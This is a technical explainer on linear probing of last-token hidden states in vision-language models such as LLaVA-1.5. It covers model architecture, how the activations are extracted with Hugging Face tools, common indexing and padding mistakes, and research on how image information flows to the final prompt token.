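# Linear probing of last-token activations in vision-language models

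## How a vision-language model carries an image to its answer

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, given a photograph of a dog and the question "Does this image show an animal?", it should answer "yes". To produce that answer, the model computes many intermediate vectors, called hidden states or activations. Linear probing tests what information about the image those vectors contain. Without changing the model, the researcher collects one vector for each of many images and trains a simple linear classifier, the probe, to predict some fact about the image from the vector alone. Researchers usually use the vector at the last token, the final position of the prompt, because the model predicts the first word of its answer from that position. Obtaining this vector takes only one forward pass, which is one run of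 the prompt through all the layers.

What a successful probe is evidence for depends a good deal on how the vector came to hold what it holds.

### From photograph to image tokens

Several of the main probing studies use LLaVA, an open-source VLM with an unusually simple design. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model, built by joining two existing networks: CLIP, which turns images into vectors, and Vicuna, a language model. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced its successor, LLaVA-1.5, which has a different connection between the two networks and takes larger input images.

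When the photograph of the dog goes into the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the software first crops the image to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. The vision encoder, which came from CLIP, divides the square into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. It turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through its own stack of layers. In these layers, each vector can incorporate information from all the others, so the vector for a patch of brown fur may already reflect the ear beside it.

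A projector then maps each of these vectors into the input space of the language model. In the original LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix, H = W · Z, where Z holds the encoder's features, W is the learned matrix and H is the output. LLaVA-1.5 replaces it with a small two-layer network, which outputs 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, the same width as the language model's word vectors. These outputs are called image tokens, but the name is slightly misleading, because the vector for a patch showing a dog is not the vector for the word "dog". *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) points out that the projector's output has no meaning when decoded through the vocabulary.

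A tokenizer splits the question into words and fragments of words, and the model looks up a learned vector for each piece. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". The image and text vectors then go into one sequence. In the template that *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks* (Yu and Lee, 2025) used for LLaVA-1.5, a marker for the user's turn comes first, then the image, then the question, and finally a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The last token comes from this final marker. The image fills 576 positions in the sequence, compared with a few dozen for the text.

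Liu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA in two stages. They first trained only the projector, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions. They then trained the projector and the language model together, keeping the encoder frozen in both stages. The encoder therefore learned nothing from the questions, and if it drops a detail of the image, later parts of the model can only guess at it.

### The residual stream

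From here on the language model does the work. It accounts for more than 95% of the parameters of LLaVA-1.5-7B, by the count of Neo and colleagues, and it consists of 32 layers of identical design. At every position of the sequence the model keeps a vector of 4,096 numbers, and each layer adds something to that vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. For VLMs, Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vocabulary*, write the update in a form equivalent to

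h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

where h(l) stands for the hidden states of all positions after layer l, and f for whatever the next layer computes from them. The hidden state after layer 32 is therefore the input vector plus 32 additions.

Each addition has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. For a given position, it computes a weight for every position it may draw on, takes a weighted average of linearly transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result. The feed-forward network works on one position at a time and computes new features from the information already there. Keller and Eisenmann illustrate the effect of context with the word "bat". Its vector may start with features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. In the dog example, attention might carry information about fur and ears to the final position,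 where the feed-forward network could turn it into a feature closer to "animal present".

Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, measured both kinds of addition in 15 VLMs. They found that attention mostly rearranged information within the directions that the hidden states already spanned, while the feed-forward networks introduced new directions. When they replaced learned attention weights with preset values, including random noise, the models did about as well or better on most of their datasets. This suggests that the exact weights matter less than one would expect. Attention is still necessary, however, because no other component carries information from the image positions to the position where the answer forms.

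### The causal mask

In the language model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. For example, a prompt might have five tokens: two for the left and right halves of a picture, then "dog", "?", and the marker that opens the answer. The table lists what each position can attend to.

| Receiving position | 1 (left half) | 2 (right half) | 3 ("dog") | 4 ("?") | 5 (answer marker) |
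|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left half) | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 2 (right half) | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 ("dog") | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 4 ("?") | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 5 (answer marker) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The model gets this pattern by adding a causal mask to its attention scores before it turns them into weights. The mask is 0 wherever the table has "yes" and minus infinity wherever it has "no". The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, later positions get a weight of exactly zero. For example, if position 3 has raw scores of 2, 1, 0, 3 and 1 for the five positions, its weights are 0.67, 0.24, 0.09, 0 and 0, so the fourth position gets no weight even though its raw score is the highest.

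The image tokens therefore cannot draw on a question that comes after them. At every layer, the vectors at the 576 image positions are the same whatever the user asks about the dog. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) notes that they encode only what the image itself makes available. The last position is the only one that can draw on the image and the entire prompt. Before the first layer, it holds only the vector for its own token, which is identical for every photograph, so a probe there could only guess. Any information about the image that appears there later has arrived through attention.

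All this depends on the order of the input. Liu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA with the image placed at random before or after the first question. When the question comes first, the image tokens can attend to it. A few VLMs, such as Gemma 3, also remove the causal mask among the tokens of a single image, so each can attend to all the others.

### From the last hidden state to a word

After layer 32, the model rescales the vector at the last position (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one column of 4,096 weights for each vocabulary entry, so the multiplication gives each entry a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "yes" scores 2 points higher than "no", it gets e², or about 7.4, times the probability. For a longer reply, the model would append the chosen token and run again, but the first word is usually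 the whole answer to a yes/no question. LLaVA-1.5 learned to keep its replies short on request because Liu and colleagues ended its short-answer training questions with the instruction "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." They argue that prompts that leave the format unclear can push a model into short answers even in ordinary conversation.

Because the unembedding is linear, whether "yes" scores higher than "no" depends on a single weighted sum of the 4,096 normalised numbers. The weights are the difference between the unembedding columns for the two words. The vector can vary in thousands of other directions without affecting the comparison.

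### What a linear probe is for

A linear probe is a linear classifier (or, for quantities such as a count, a linear regressor) that a researcher trains on a model's hidden states while the model stays frozen. In the simplest case, it learns one weight for each number in the vector and predicts from the weighted sum. Researchers use probes because a one-word answer can reveal little about the thousands of numbers in the vector behind it. The original LLaVA, for instance, tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions whatever the image, which Liu and colleagues attributed to a lack of short-answer examples in its training data. Yu and Lee asked LLaVA-1.5 whether each photograph showed an animal, kept only photographs of dogs to which it answered "yes", and trained 32 probes, one per layer, to predict the breed from the last-token vector. Since the answer was the same for every photograph they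 kept, any information about the breed had to come from the vectors.

A linear probe also suits the model's structure. Elhage and colleagues observe that every layer takes its input from the residual stream through a linear projection, and that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that act on it, would not change the model's behaviour. The 4,096 numbers therefore need not mean anything individually. It makes more sense to look for weighted combinations of them, as a linear probe does and as the model's own components roughly do.

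### Where the method came from

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, studied image classifiers, networks whose only output is a category. They compared their probes to thermometers, because the probes measure the network at many points without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, a classifier for the ImageNet photo collection, a probe after the first residual block misclassified 94% of the validation images. The error fell at almost every subsequent block and reached 31% after the last. This steady decline surprised them because the training objective does not require the intermediate layers to make categories linearly separable.

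Language researchers had independently arrived at much the same idea. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to 2015, when Arne Köhn and, separately, Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) made the approach more systematic in *What you can cram into a single vector*, devising ten tasks for vectors that represent whole sentences. Each task provided 100,000 examples for training a probe to recover a property such as the sentence's length or the tense of its main verb. They kept to simple properties because success on a complicated task leaves it unclear what a classifier relied on. When large language models arrived, the final position became a natural place to probe. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) chose it in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under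 Knowledge Conflicts* because the first answer token comes from there. Their probes on the middle layers of Llama 3 8B predicted with about 90% accuracy whether a supplied text contradicted what the model had memorised.

Cao, Gan and colleagues (2020) believed their paper, *Behind the Scene*, was the first thorough analysis of models that combine images and text. It covers UNITER and LXMERT, which predate the LLaVA design. Both models gather the meaning of the input in a special classification token at the start of the sequence. This works only because they have no causal mask, which would prevent the first token from attending to any token but itself. In UNITER, the classification token attended more to text than to image regions.

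Probing of LLaVA-style models has recently become finer-grained. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a study of how VLMs represent diagrams, trained separate probes on the vision encoder, the image positions and the text positions. For questions about documents, *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026) trained four classifiers at every layer, one each for the image tokens, the text tokens, all tokens together and the last token alone. It then compared the probes' accuracy with that of the model's own answers.

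### Present, decodable, used

Asking what a model has "registered" about an image conflates three questions: whether the vector contains the information, whether a linear probe can decode it, and whether the model uses it.

Alain and Bengio use the data processing inequality to describe what information can be present in a network's layers: if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. No layer can therefore add to the information the image supplied. In a VLM, the inequality applies to the hidden states of all positions taken together, but not to the last position alone, which starts with no information about the image and gains some as it passes through the layers.

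A property is linearly decodable if a linear probe predicts it, on inputs not used to train the probe, better than chance and better than suitable controls. This depends on the form of the information as well as its presence. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a dump of hexadecimal code that contains more information, and note that a person could process only the photograph in time to save their life. In their ResNet-50 results, probes improved with depth although the information could only shrink. A failed probe therefore does not show that the property is absent, because the model may hold it in a form that no weighted sum picks up. Veikherman and colleagues warn that a positive result may rest on spurious cues, in which case the vector holds something that correlates with the property in the data and perhaps not the property itself.

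According to Belinkov, early probing work largely took for granted that the model uses the information a probe finds. But the probe and the model are trained separately, so the model may not rely on the directions that the probe finds. VLMs clearly can encode information without using it. Veikherman and colleagues give the example of a model that calls a red traffic light green, and ask whether it failed to encode the red or encoded it and failed to use it. Using a probe on the image tokens, they estimate that the evidence for the right answer was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's on questions about colour, material and shape. Their more cautious lower bounds, which still rest on an assumption about how the probe behaves, are 77.5% and 61.0%.

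To test directly whether a model uses the information a probe decodes, researchers have to change the hidden states, and the language-model experiments that Belinkov reviews had mixed results. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues shifted hidden states in the direction a probe indicated, and their model got better at matching verbs to subjects. Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed properties that probes had decoded well, and found that the model's word predictions did not necessarily get much worse.

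## Extracting the last-token vector from one forward pass

Training a probe requires a file that pairs each image's label with the model's hidden states for that image. Researchers commonly produce this file with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which runs many open VLMs through one set of commands. The code is short, but most mistakes in it still produce vectors of the right length, and a probe trained on the wrong vectors can score well above chance, so each step needs its own check.

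### The procedure

For each image, the extraction goes as follows:

1. Put the question into the model's chat template, the pattern of turn markers that the model saw in training, and end with the marker that opens the assistant's turn.
2. Replace the image placeholder in the text with one placeholder per image token.
3. Run the prompt through the model once, without generating an answer.
4. Find the last position that holds a real token, and read the hidden state there after every layer.
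5. Save these vectors with the label.

In pseudocode, for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

```
model.eval()
for each (image, question, label):
    text   = chat_template(image, question, open_assistant_turn = yes)
    inputs = processor(text, image)          # 1 placeholder becomes 576
    out    = model.forward(inputs, output_hidden_states = yes)
    p      = last position where attention_mask is 1
    for l = 0 to 32:
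        save(label, l, out.hidden_states(l, p))
    save(label, out.logits(p), number of image tokens)
```

The library's processor prepares text and images. According to Hugging Face's *LLaVa* reference page, it calculates how many tokens the image needs and adds that many placeholders to the text. The model then puts the projector's outputs into those positions. The attention mask in the pseudocode, which is separate from the causal mask, has a 1 for every real token and a 0 for every padding token.

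The same forward pass also produces the logits, which are the vocabulary scores before the softmax. They show which answer the model was about to give. Yu and Lee needed the logits to discard the dog photographs that did not get a confident "yes". The most useful of the tests below also uses the logits as its reference.

### Storage

A vector of 4,096 numbers takes 8,192 bytes at two bytes per number. The library returns 33 such vectors for the last position, one before the first layer and one after each of the 32 layers, so each input takes 33 × 8,192 = 270,336 bytes. A prompt with 576 image tokens and about 64 text tokens has about 640 positions, so storing the vectors for every position takes about 640 times as much space.

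| What the researcher saves | Per input | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, one layer | 8.2 kB | 82 MB |
| Last token, all 33 states | 270 kB | 2.7 GB |
| All 640 positions, all 33 states | 173 MB | 1.73 TB |

A laptop can hold the 2.7 GB file in memory, but the data in the last row needs a separate disk. Even saving only the last token takes memory for the rest during the pass, because the library collects every position of every layer before it returns anything. For a batch of 16 prompts, that is about 2.8 GB. A forward hook avoids this. PyTorch, the framework underneath Transformers, calls this function whenever a chosen part of the network finishes running. The hook can copy only the last position, so the other 639 don't have to be kept in memory.

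### Reading the wrong position

To process several prompts at once, the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. Suppose one prompt has 620 tokens and another has 627. If the padding goes on the right, the shorter prompt ends in seven padding tokens, and index −1, the usual shorthand for the final position, refers to one of them. Its vector may look reasonable because padding tokens can attend to the real tokens before them, including the image, even though the attention mask prevents any position from attending to padding. A probe could then succeed at a position from which the model never predicts an answer.

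Hugging Face recommends padding on the left for batched generation, which puts every prompt's last token at index −1. But the padding side can change without the researcher noticing. According to Hugging Face, the model code for LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, pads on the left in evaluation mode and on the right otherwise, unless the processor has already added the padding. Forgetting the first line of the pseudocode could therefore move the last token. Using the attention mask to find the token's position works with padding on either side. To check the extraction, researchers can run some prompts alone, without padding, and compare their vectors with those from the batch.

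This comparison can also expose software faults. In *Bug Report*, atbolsh padded an image prompt for Google's Gemma 4 on the left by 13 different amounts. For 12 of them, no next-token logit moved by more than about 0.7, which is rounding noise. The exception was seven padding tokens, where one logit moved by 40 and the top prediction changed from an ordinary English word to a special audio token, although the prompt contained no audio. Prompts without an image were unaffected. atbolsh later traced the fault to padded lengths that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 32, and Google staff reproduced it. A probing study that used questions of varied length could have collected some corrupted vectors without any error message.

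Mistakes in the template also move the last token. If the researcher leaves out the option that opens the assistant's turn, the prompt stops at the end of the question, where the model is predicting a turn marker rather than an answer. Feeding in a complete conversation from a dataset, including the reference answer, does more damage because the vector then reflects the answer, and the probe can recover the label from the text alone. Truncation can also move the last token. Hugging Face warns that cutting into the image placeholders makes the model fail, but a length limit that removes only the end of the question raises no error.

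To catch all three, the researcher can turn the last few token IDs back into text. For LLaVA-1.5, the final token should be a colon, which ends the assistant's marker. The top prediction should also be a plausible answer, such as "Yes" or "No". Comparing printed templates is less reliable. For example, Yu and Lee print a line break before the assistant's marker where Hugging Face's documented format has a space. They may have added the break only for legibility, but the two versions would produce different tokens.

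The library's `generate` command, which writes out an answer, can also return hidden states. It sorts them first by generated token and then by layer, while `forward` sorts them by layer only. As a result, `hidden_states[0][-1]` gives the final layer's states for the prompt with `generate`, but the input vectors of the last prompt in the batch with `forward`. A question on Hugging Face's forum, *Outputs.hidden_states … always returns the same logit regardless of the question*, contains a related indexing mistake. The user's code decodes each layer's states into words but then picks the word at the first position of the prompt. The causal mask prevents that position from drawing on anything later, so its word cannot depend on the question.

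Changing the image while keeping the question fixed is a simple test for such slips. At the true last position, the vector should be the same for both images before the first layer and different after it. If it stays the same at every layer, the code is reading a position before the image, and if it already differs before the first layer, the code is reading an image token.

The number of image tokens also affects the last token's position. LLaVA-1.5 always uses 576, but Yu and Lee note that LLaVA-NeXT uses four times as many and that Qwen2-VL's number varies with the resolution. Resizing images for a model like Qwen2-VL changes both the amount of detail and the length of the prompt, so a fixed index that finds the last token for one image may miss it for the next. Older versions of Transformers caused another problem for LLaVA because they expanded the image placeholder inside the model.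 The processor's attention mask was then several hundred positions shorter than the hidden states, and a last position computed from the mask fell among the image tokens. Saving the number of image tokens with every vector helps, as does checking that the mask and the hidden states have the same length.

### Reading the wrong layer

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, but the Hugging Face library's list of hidden states has 33 entries. The library's documentation describes the first entry as the output of the embeddings, which is the input to layer 1. Counting from 0, entry 15 is therefore the hidden state after layer 15. A researcher who calls entry 0 "layer 1" shifts every layer's result by one, which can matter when accuracy changes sharply between layers. In *EgoArgus*, Tang, Liu and Yen (2026) trained last-token probes on every layer of four VLMs to predict which of four options the model itself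 would choose. For Qwen3.5-2B, accuracy rose from 49.5% at layer 15 to 94.5% at layer 16. Anyone who later intervenes at the layer where accuracy jumps needs the right number. Module names can cause the same mistake because they count layers from 0, so the module numbered 14 is the fifteenth layer.

In LLaVA-1.5, the researcher can check that entry 0 of the hidden states at the last position equals the last token's learned vector in the embedding table. The researcher should also count the entries. Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* explains that the library collects hidden states with hooks attached to a particular class of layer. If someone builds a model by hand with custom layers and does not update the library's record of these classes, the hooks never fire and those layers' hidden states are not collected.

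In language models, the field `last_hidden_state` holds the last layer's output after the final normalisation, although Hugging Face's *Model outputs* describes it simply as the output of the last layer. zucchini-nlp (2025), a developer of the library, explains that for language models the library also replaces the last entry in the list of hidden states with this normalised version, while most vision models return the state from before normalisation. For LLaVA-1.5, entries 1 to 31 are the residual stream after each layer, and entry 32 is the residual stream after layer 32, rescaled by the normalisation. This rescaling can distort the end of a layer profile. A hook on the last layer gives the unnormalised vector.

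Reproducing the model's own logits shows which version the file contains. In LLaVA-1.5's language model, the final steps are

norm(h) = g · h / rms(h), logits = U · norm(h)

where h is the residual stream after layer 32, rms(h) is the square root of the mean of its squared numbers, g is a learned list of 4,096 weights that multiply the numbers one by one, and U is the unembedding matrix, written here with one row per vocabulary entry. (The real formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) If the saved vector is unnormalised, applying both steps should give the logits from the same pass, up to rounding. If it is already normalised, the second step alone should do so. Normalising twice gives wrong scores because the weights g act twice. For example, if h = (3, 4) and g = (2, 0.5), the two numbers come out in the ratio 3 to 1 after one normalisation and 12 to 1 after two. It is also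 safer to call the model's own normalisation than to rewrite it. The code in the forum question subtracts the mean first, which the formula above does not do.

This test catches a wrong position as well as a wrong normalisation, but it covers only the last layer. It also cannot detect a fault that affects the whole pass. With Gemma 4, for example, a vector from the faulty padded run would have reproduced that run's faulty logits. The reference logits should therefore come from a separate run without padding, on a prompt the researcher has inspected.

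A hook can also return the wrong vector, because a researcher can attach it anywhere, including the middle of a layer. *vlm lens*, a page by one of the designers of the toolkit VLM-Lens, gives the example of a module called `post_attention_layernorm` in the layer numbered 14. In LLaMA-type models, this module rescales the residual stream after attention adds its output and before the feed-forward network adds its own. The result can be worth probing, but it is not the hidden state after that layer. To check a series of hidden states, the researcher can subtract the state before a layer from the state after it. The difference should equal the sum of that layer's attention and feed-forward outputs. For layer 32, this check requires the unnormalised state.

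Versions of Transformers before February 2026 could also mix up states between inputs when two threads ran the same model at once. Each thread could interfere with the other's collection, making the collected outputs essentially random (Cyrilvallez, 2026, *Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation*). The developers fixed this in version 5 but not in version 4. Comparing the vectors with those from a single-threaded run on the same inputs would reveal the problem.

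### Image preparation and precision

Even if the position and the layer are right, the model may have received a different image from the one the researcher labelled. When the processor crops a 640 by 480 pixel photograph to a square for LLaVA-1.5, it removes a quarter of the width, and with it any object near the left or right edge. If the photograph is labelled as containing a dog and the dog was cropped out, the label no longer matches what the model saw. Hugging Face notes that users who want to match the logits of the original LLaVA code must switch on an option that pads the image to a square, which keeps the whole photograph. Either choice can be reasonable, but they produce different vectors. Researchers can check what the model received in a few minutes by converting some of the processor's outputs back into pictures.

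Low precision is usually a smaller problem. The two common two-byte formats are bfloat16, whose rounding error can reach about 0.4% of a number, and float16, which is roughly eight times finer but turns anything much above 65,504 into infinity. A few coordinates of a hidden state can be far larger than the rest, so the saved file should be checked for infinite values. Rounding also complicates the logit test. In atbolsh's unpadded run, "I" and "The" tied for first place at 27.25, and bfloat16 numbers of that size are 0.125 apart. A check that compares only the top word could then fail because of rounding alone, so it is better to compare the scores within a tolerance. The researcher can test whether precision affects the result by extracting vectors for a few hundred images again at four bytes per number and training the probe on both versions.

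### Tools that work across models

*From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the library's own option is enough for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but that many other VLMs need poorly documented adjustments and different models often require conflicting software packages. TransformerLens, a widely used toolkit for looking inside language models, is designed mainly for text. The paper's toolkit, VLM-Lens, covers 16 base VLMs and more than 30 variants, including LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, InternVL and Molmo.

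A user of VLM-Lens writes a short configuration file that names the model, the image folder, the prompt and the modules to record. A single command then loads the model, formats the prompt, attaches a hook to each named module, runs the forward pass and saves the outputs in a database. It removes the hooks after each run so they cannot affect the next one. Each record contains the model, the image path, the prompt, the label, the layer name, the tensor and the tensor's dimensions. Another option lists all of a model's module names. Each model comes with installation instructions for its own software environment. A developer can add support for a new model by writing one class, without changing the core code.

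VLM-Lens handles much of the tedious work, but the user still has to name the right module and pick the right position. For the residual stream, the module should be the whole layer, because its output includes both the attention and MLP additions. The last layer's output comes before the final normalisation, so the final vector from VLM-Lens can differ from the last one in the list that Transformers returns for the same model.

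Sheta and colleagues demonstrate the toolkit by probing eight models, but they averaged the vectors over all input tokens instead of using the last token's, and they trained a small two-layer network instead of a linear probe. The network predicted the answers to questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The probes for Qwen2-VL and MiniCPM-o were almost perfect on many kinds of question, whereas those for LLaVA-1.5-7B did only slightly better than controls with shuffled labels. They interpret this small margin as a sign of weaker competence, but the averaging may have contributed to it. About 90% of the positions in a LLaVA-1.5 prompt are image tokens, and if the image comes first, their vectors cannot reflect which object the question is about. A last-token probe might give a different ranking of the models.

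*Spectra* (Neo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a library for Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and SmolVLM that lets researchers analyse attention patterns and replace activations during a run, as well as save vectors. Hugging Face provides a debugging tool for checking where a value came from, which traces a forward pass and can write the record to a file. Its example uses LLaVA-1.5-7B and specifies a forward call rather than `generate`.

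### What one pass costs and leaves out

A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. With 7 billion parameters and 640 tokens, that is about 9 trillion operations. A GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would need about 0.09 seconds per image, or 15 minutes for 10,000 images, plus the time to load and prepare them. Recording adds little time. Cyrilvallez timed short text prompts on Llama 3.1 8B at 33.3 milliseconds without recording and 34.1 with it. Those runs recorded attention weights, so the figure for hidden states may differ somewhat.

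The pass ends when the model has computed scores for the first token of its answer, so the file contains nothing the model computes after that. If the answer is "golden retriever", the last-token vector directly determines only the first token of "golden", and the model computes new hidden states for each later token. This hardly matters for a one-word answer, but it matters much more when a model writes out its reasoning first. A model asked how many chairs are in a picture might list them one by one and reach the total only at the end. The last token of the prompt then predicts the first word of the reasoning, and some chat templates even end with a marker that opens the reasoning. A probe that fails to find the total in the last-token vector does not show that the model cannot count the chairs, because the model may count them as it writes.

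Saving the later states is possible but takes more time and storage. A 300-token reply adds 299 positions, since the model doesn't need to process the last token it writes, and all 33 states for these positions take up about 81 MB. The model also generates the tokens one at a time, whereas it processes the whole prompt at once. Replies differ in length and wording from image to image, so the researcher must decide which positions are comparable.

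## Why researchers read the last token, and what other positions hold

A forward pass produces a hidden state at every position of the prompt, so researchers must choose which of several hundred vectors to probe. Most choose the last token's. How well this works depends on what they want to know and on how information about the image reaches that token.

### The case for the last token

Researchers read the last token because it can draw on the image and the entire question, and because the model computes the first word of its answer from it. The last token is also practical to probe because its activation is a single vector whose length depends only on the model. The number of image tokens, by contrast, can vary with the image, and LLaVA-NeXT can use up to 2,880 of them, five times as many as LLaVA-1.5. With the last token, the same probe can be used on images of any resolution.

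Wen and Tan (2026), in *Beyond Generative Decoding*, relied on these properties to predict the sentiment of video clips from the last token of Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that also accepts audio. When they trained the same model to write the score as text instead, the average error more than doubled. However, they fine-tuned the model together with the small network that read the vector, so training could add sentiment information to the last token, which can't happen when probing a frozen model.

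Comparisons on frozen models also favour the last token. In *Monkey Jump* (2026), linear probes predicted task labels with 82–90% accuracy from the last token, against 47–57% from the thirtieth-to-last token. For text-only language models, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) compares the last token with the average and the maximum over all tokens. The last token was significantly better in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. In *ReLope* (2026), which uses probes to predict whether a VLM's answer will be correct, the last token was the best fixed choice in a sweep over positions and layers.

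The last token can also have a large advantage in trained systems. In *M3DR* (2025), a document-retrieval model built on Gemma 3 scored 49.3 on a standard ranking measure with the last token and 35.9 with the mean of all tokens. This is weaker evidence for probing, since developers train retrieval models to make the chosen vector useful.

Whether an answer is correct depends on both the image and the question, so a probe for correctness has an advantage at the last token, which can draw on both. The last token has no such advantage for a label that depends only on the image, such as a dog's breed. It may be worse than the image tokens if the question doesn't involve the breed, because the model may not carry that information to the last token.

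### How image information reaches the last token

Information from the image can reach the last token directly, when the last token attends to image tokens, or indirectly, when the question's tokens attend to image tokens and the last token then attends to the question's tokens. Researchers distinguish these routes mainly by attention knockout. They set selected entries of the attention mask to minus infinity, such as those that let the last token attend to the image, and measure how much worse the model's answers become.

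Neo and colleagues tried this in 2024 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 100 photographs and questions such as "What is on the bed?" They blocked the last token from attending to the image tokens that covered the object and to their immediate neighbours. Blocking in layers 15 to 24 left 82% of the original performance, and blocking in all layers left 67%. They concluded that the model extracts object information directly from the image tokens in its middle and late layers. But since two thirds of the performance remained, the information must also have arrived through the text or from other parts of the image.

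Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They tested LLaVA-1.5-13B on six types of question about photographs, such as "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", keeping only the questions it answered correctly. They blocked connections in windows of nine layers and measured the relative change in the answer's probability, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.56 counts as −30%. Blocking the last token's connections to the image made little difference for most question types. Blocking its connections to the question lowered the probability by up to about 30%, mainly in the middle layers.

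Blocking the question's tokens from attending to the image had the largest effects. The probability of the correct answer fell by about 60% on average when the block covered the first few layers, and by about 21% for four of the six question types when it was around layer 10. The early drop came mostly from blocking image patches that did not contain the objects in the question, while the later drop came mostly from blocking the patches that contained them. Zhang and colleagues infer that the question's tokens first receive general information about the image, then information about the relevant objects, and that the last token then receives the result. They also applied the unembedding matrix to the last token's hidden state after every layer, and found that the probability of the correct answer rose around the middle layers from near zero to between 20% and 70%, depending on the question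 type.

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, explain much of the disagreement. A knockout shows whether a model can work without a connection, but not whether the model normally uses that connection. They therefore used patching. They ran the model on two images with the same question but different answers, copied the hidden states of one group of tokens from the second run into the first, and checked which image the answer now matched. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-4B when they copied the states of all the question's tokens at every layer.

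| Task | Images | Answer followed the copied text states | Answer followed the original image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | Synthetic | 0% | 100% |
| Naming an object | Natural | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| Position relative to another object | Synthetic | 98% | 2% |
| Position relative to another object | Natural | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Position in the image | Synthetic | 0% | 100% |
| Position in the image | Natural | 89.9% | 10.1% |

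The model thus gets object names directly from the image and spatial relations through the text. The route for an object's position in the image depends on the kind of picture. The prompt also affects the route. When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers in the question, object naming shifted towards the text route.

Their knockouts on the same model show that that method can mislead. Blocking the last token from the image did not reduce accuracy at naming objects, although patching showed that the model normally uses this connection. The model apparently switched to the text route. In another test, they replaced the image with noise and copied in the text states from a run with the original photograph. The model still named 81.9% of the objects correctly, so the question's tokens held the object's identity even though the model normally reads it directly from the image.

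The markers at the end of the prompt also receive image information. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to name the main object in 200 photographs. Each layer's attention consists of several units, called heads, that compute their own weights. Kim and colleagues kept only the heads that mattered most and let image information reach just three tokens, all from the closing "ASSISTANT:" marker. This preserved 97.7% of the score for the correct answer. The words of the question received almost no information from the image. The meaning of the question probably moves to the marker first and then determines which image information moves there. Blocking only the final colon leaves the other two tokens unblocked, which may be why the model kept so much of its performance in Neo and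 colleagues' experiment.

Judgements about an image seem to depend more on information that passes through the text after the image than on what the last token reads directly from the image tokens. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) traces how VLMs reach safety verdicts on pairs of images. When the last token could not attend to any image token in any layer, at least 92% of the difference between the verdicts remained. When the text after the image could not attend to the image tokens, only 24–56% remained.

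### Attention to text and attention to the image

The last token attends mainly to text, which suggests the text route but does not settle the matter. Salazar and colleagues cite two studies that found limited attention from the final token to the image. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) gives the most detailed measurements. When InternVL2-76B was asked to describe 80 photographs, the prompt's text made up less than 5% of the tokens but received more than 60% of the attention. The attention figure is an average over all the words the model generated, so it does not describe the last prompt token specifically.

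A small share of attention can carry a lot of information. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation between how strongly a head attended to the image and how much it contributed to the answer. Some early-layer heads attended heavily to the image but contributed little.

Kaduri and colleagues also ran knockouts, and scored each new description from 0 to 1 by how well its objects matched those in the original. When the generated words could not attend to the image, the score averaged 0.4. One description still included a pigeon but omitted the bagel under it, and another included a cat in a sink but omitted the toothpaste. When the prompt's text could not attend to the image, the score was 0, and the output was an apology for being unable to describe images. The text tokens evidently hold the gist of the scene, while much of the detail stays at the image positions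 until it is used in generation. A last-token probe for the toothpaste could therefore fail even if the model would have mentioned it later in the description.

### One image, two questions

Suppose a researcher shows a model a photograph of a dog on a red sofa and asks either "Does this image show an animal?" or "Is the sofa red?" The answer to both is "yes." If the image comes before the question, the activations at the image tokens are the same for both questions at every layer. The activations at the last token differ because the question affects what attention brings to it.

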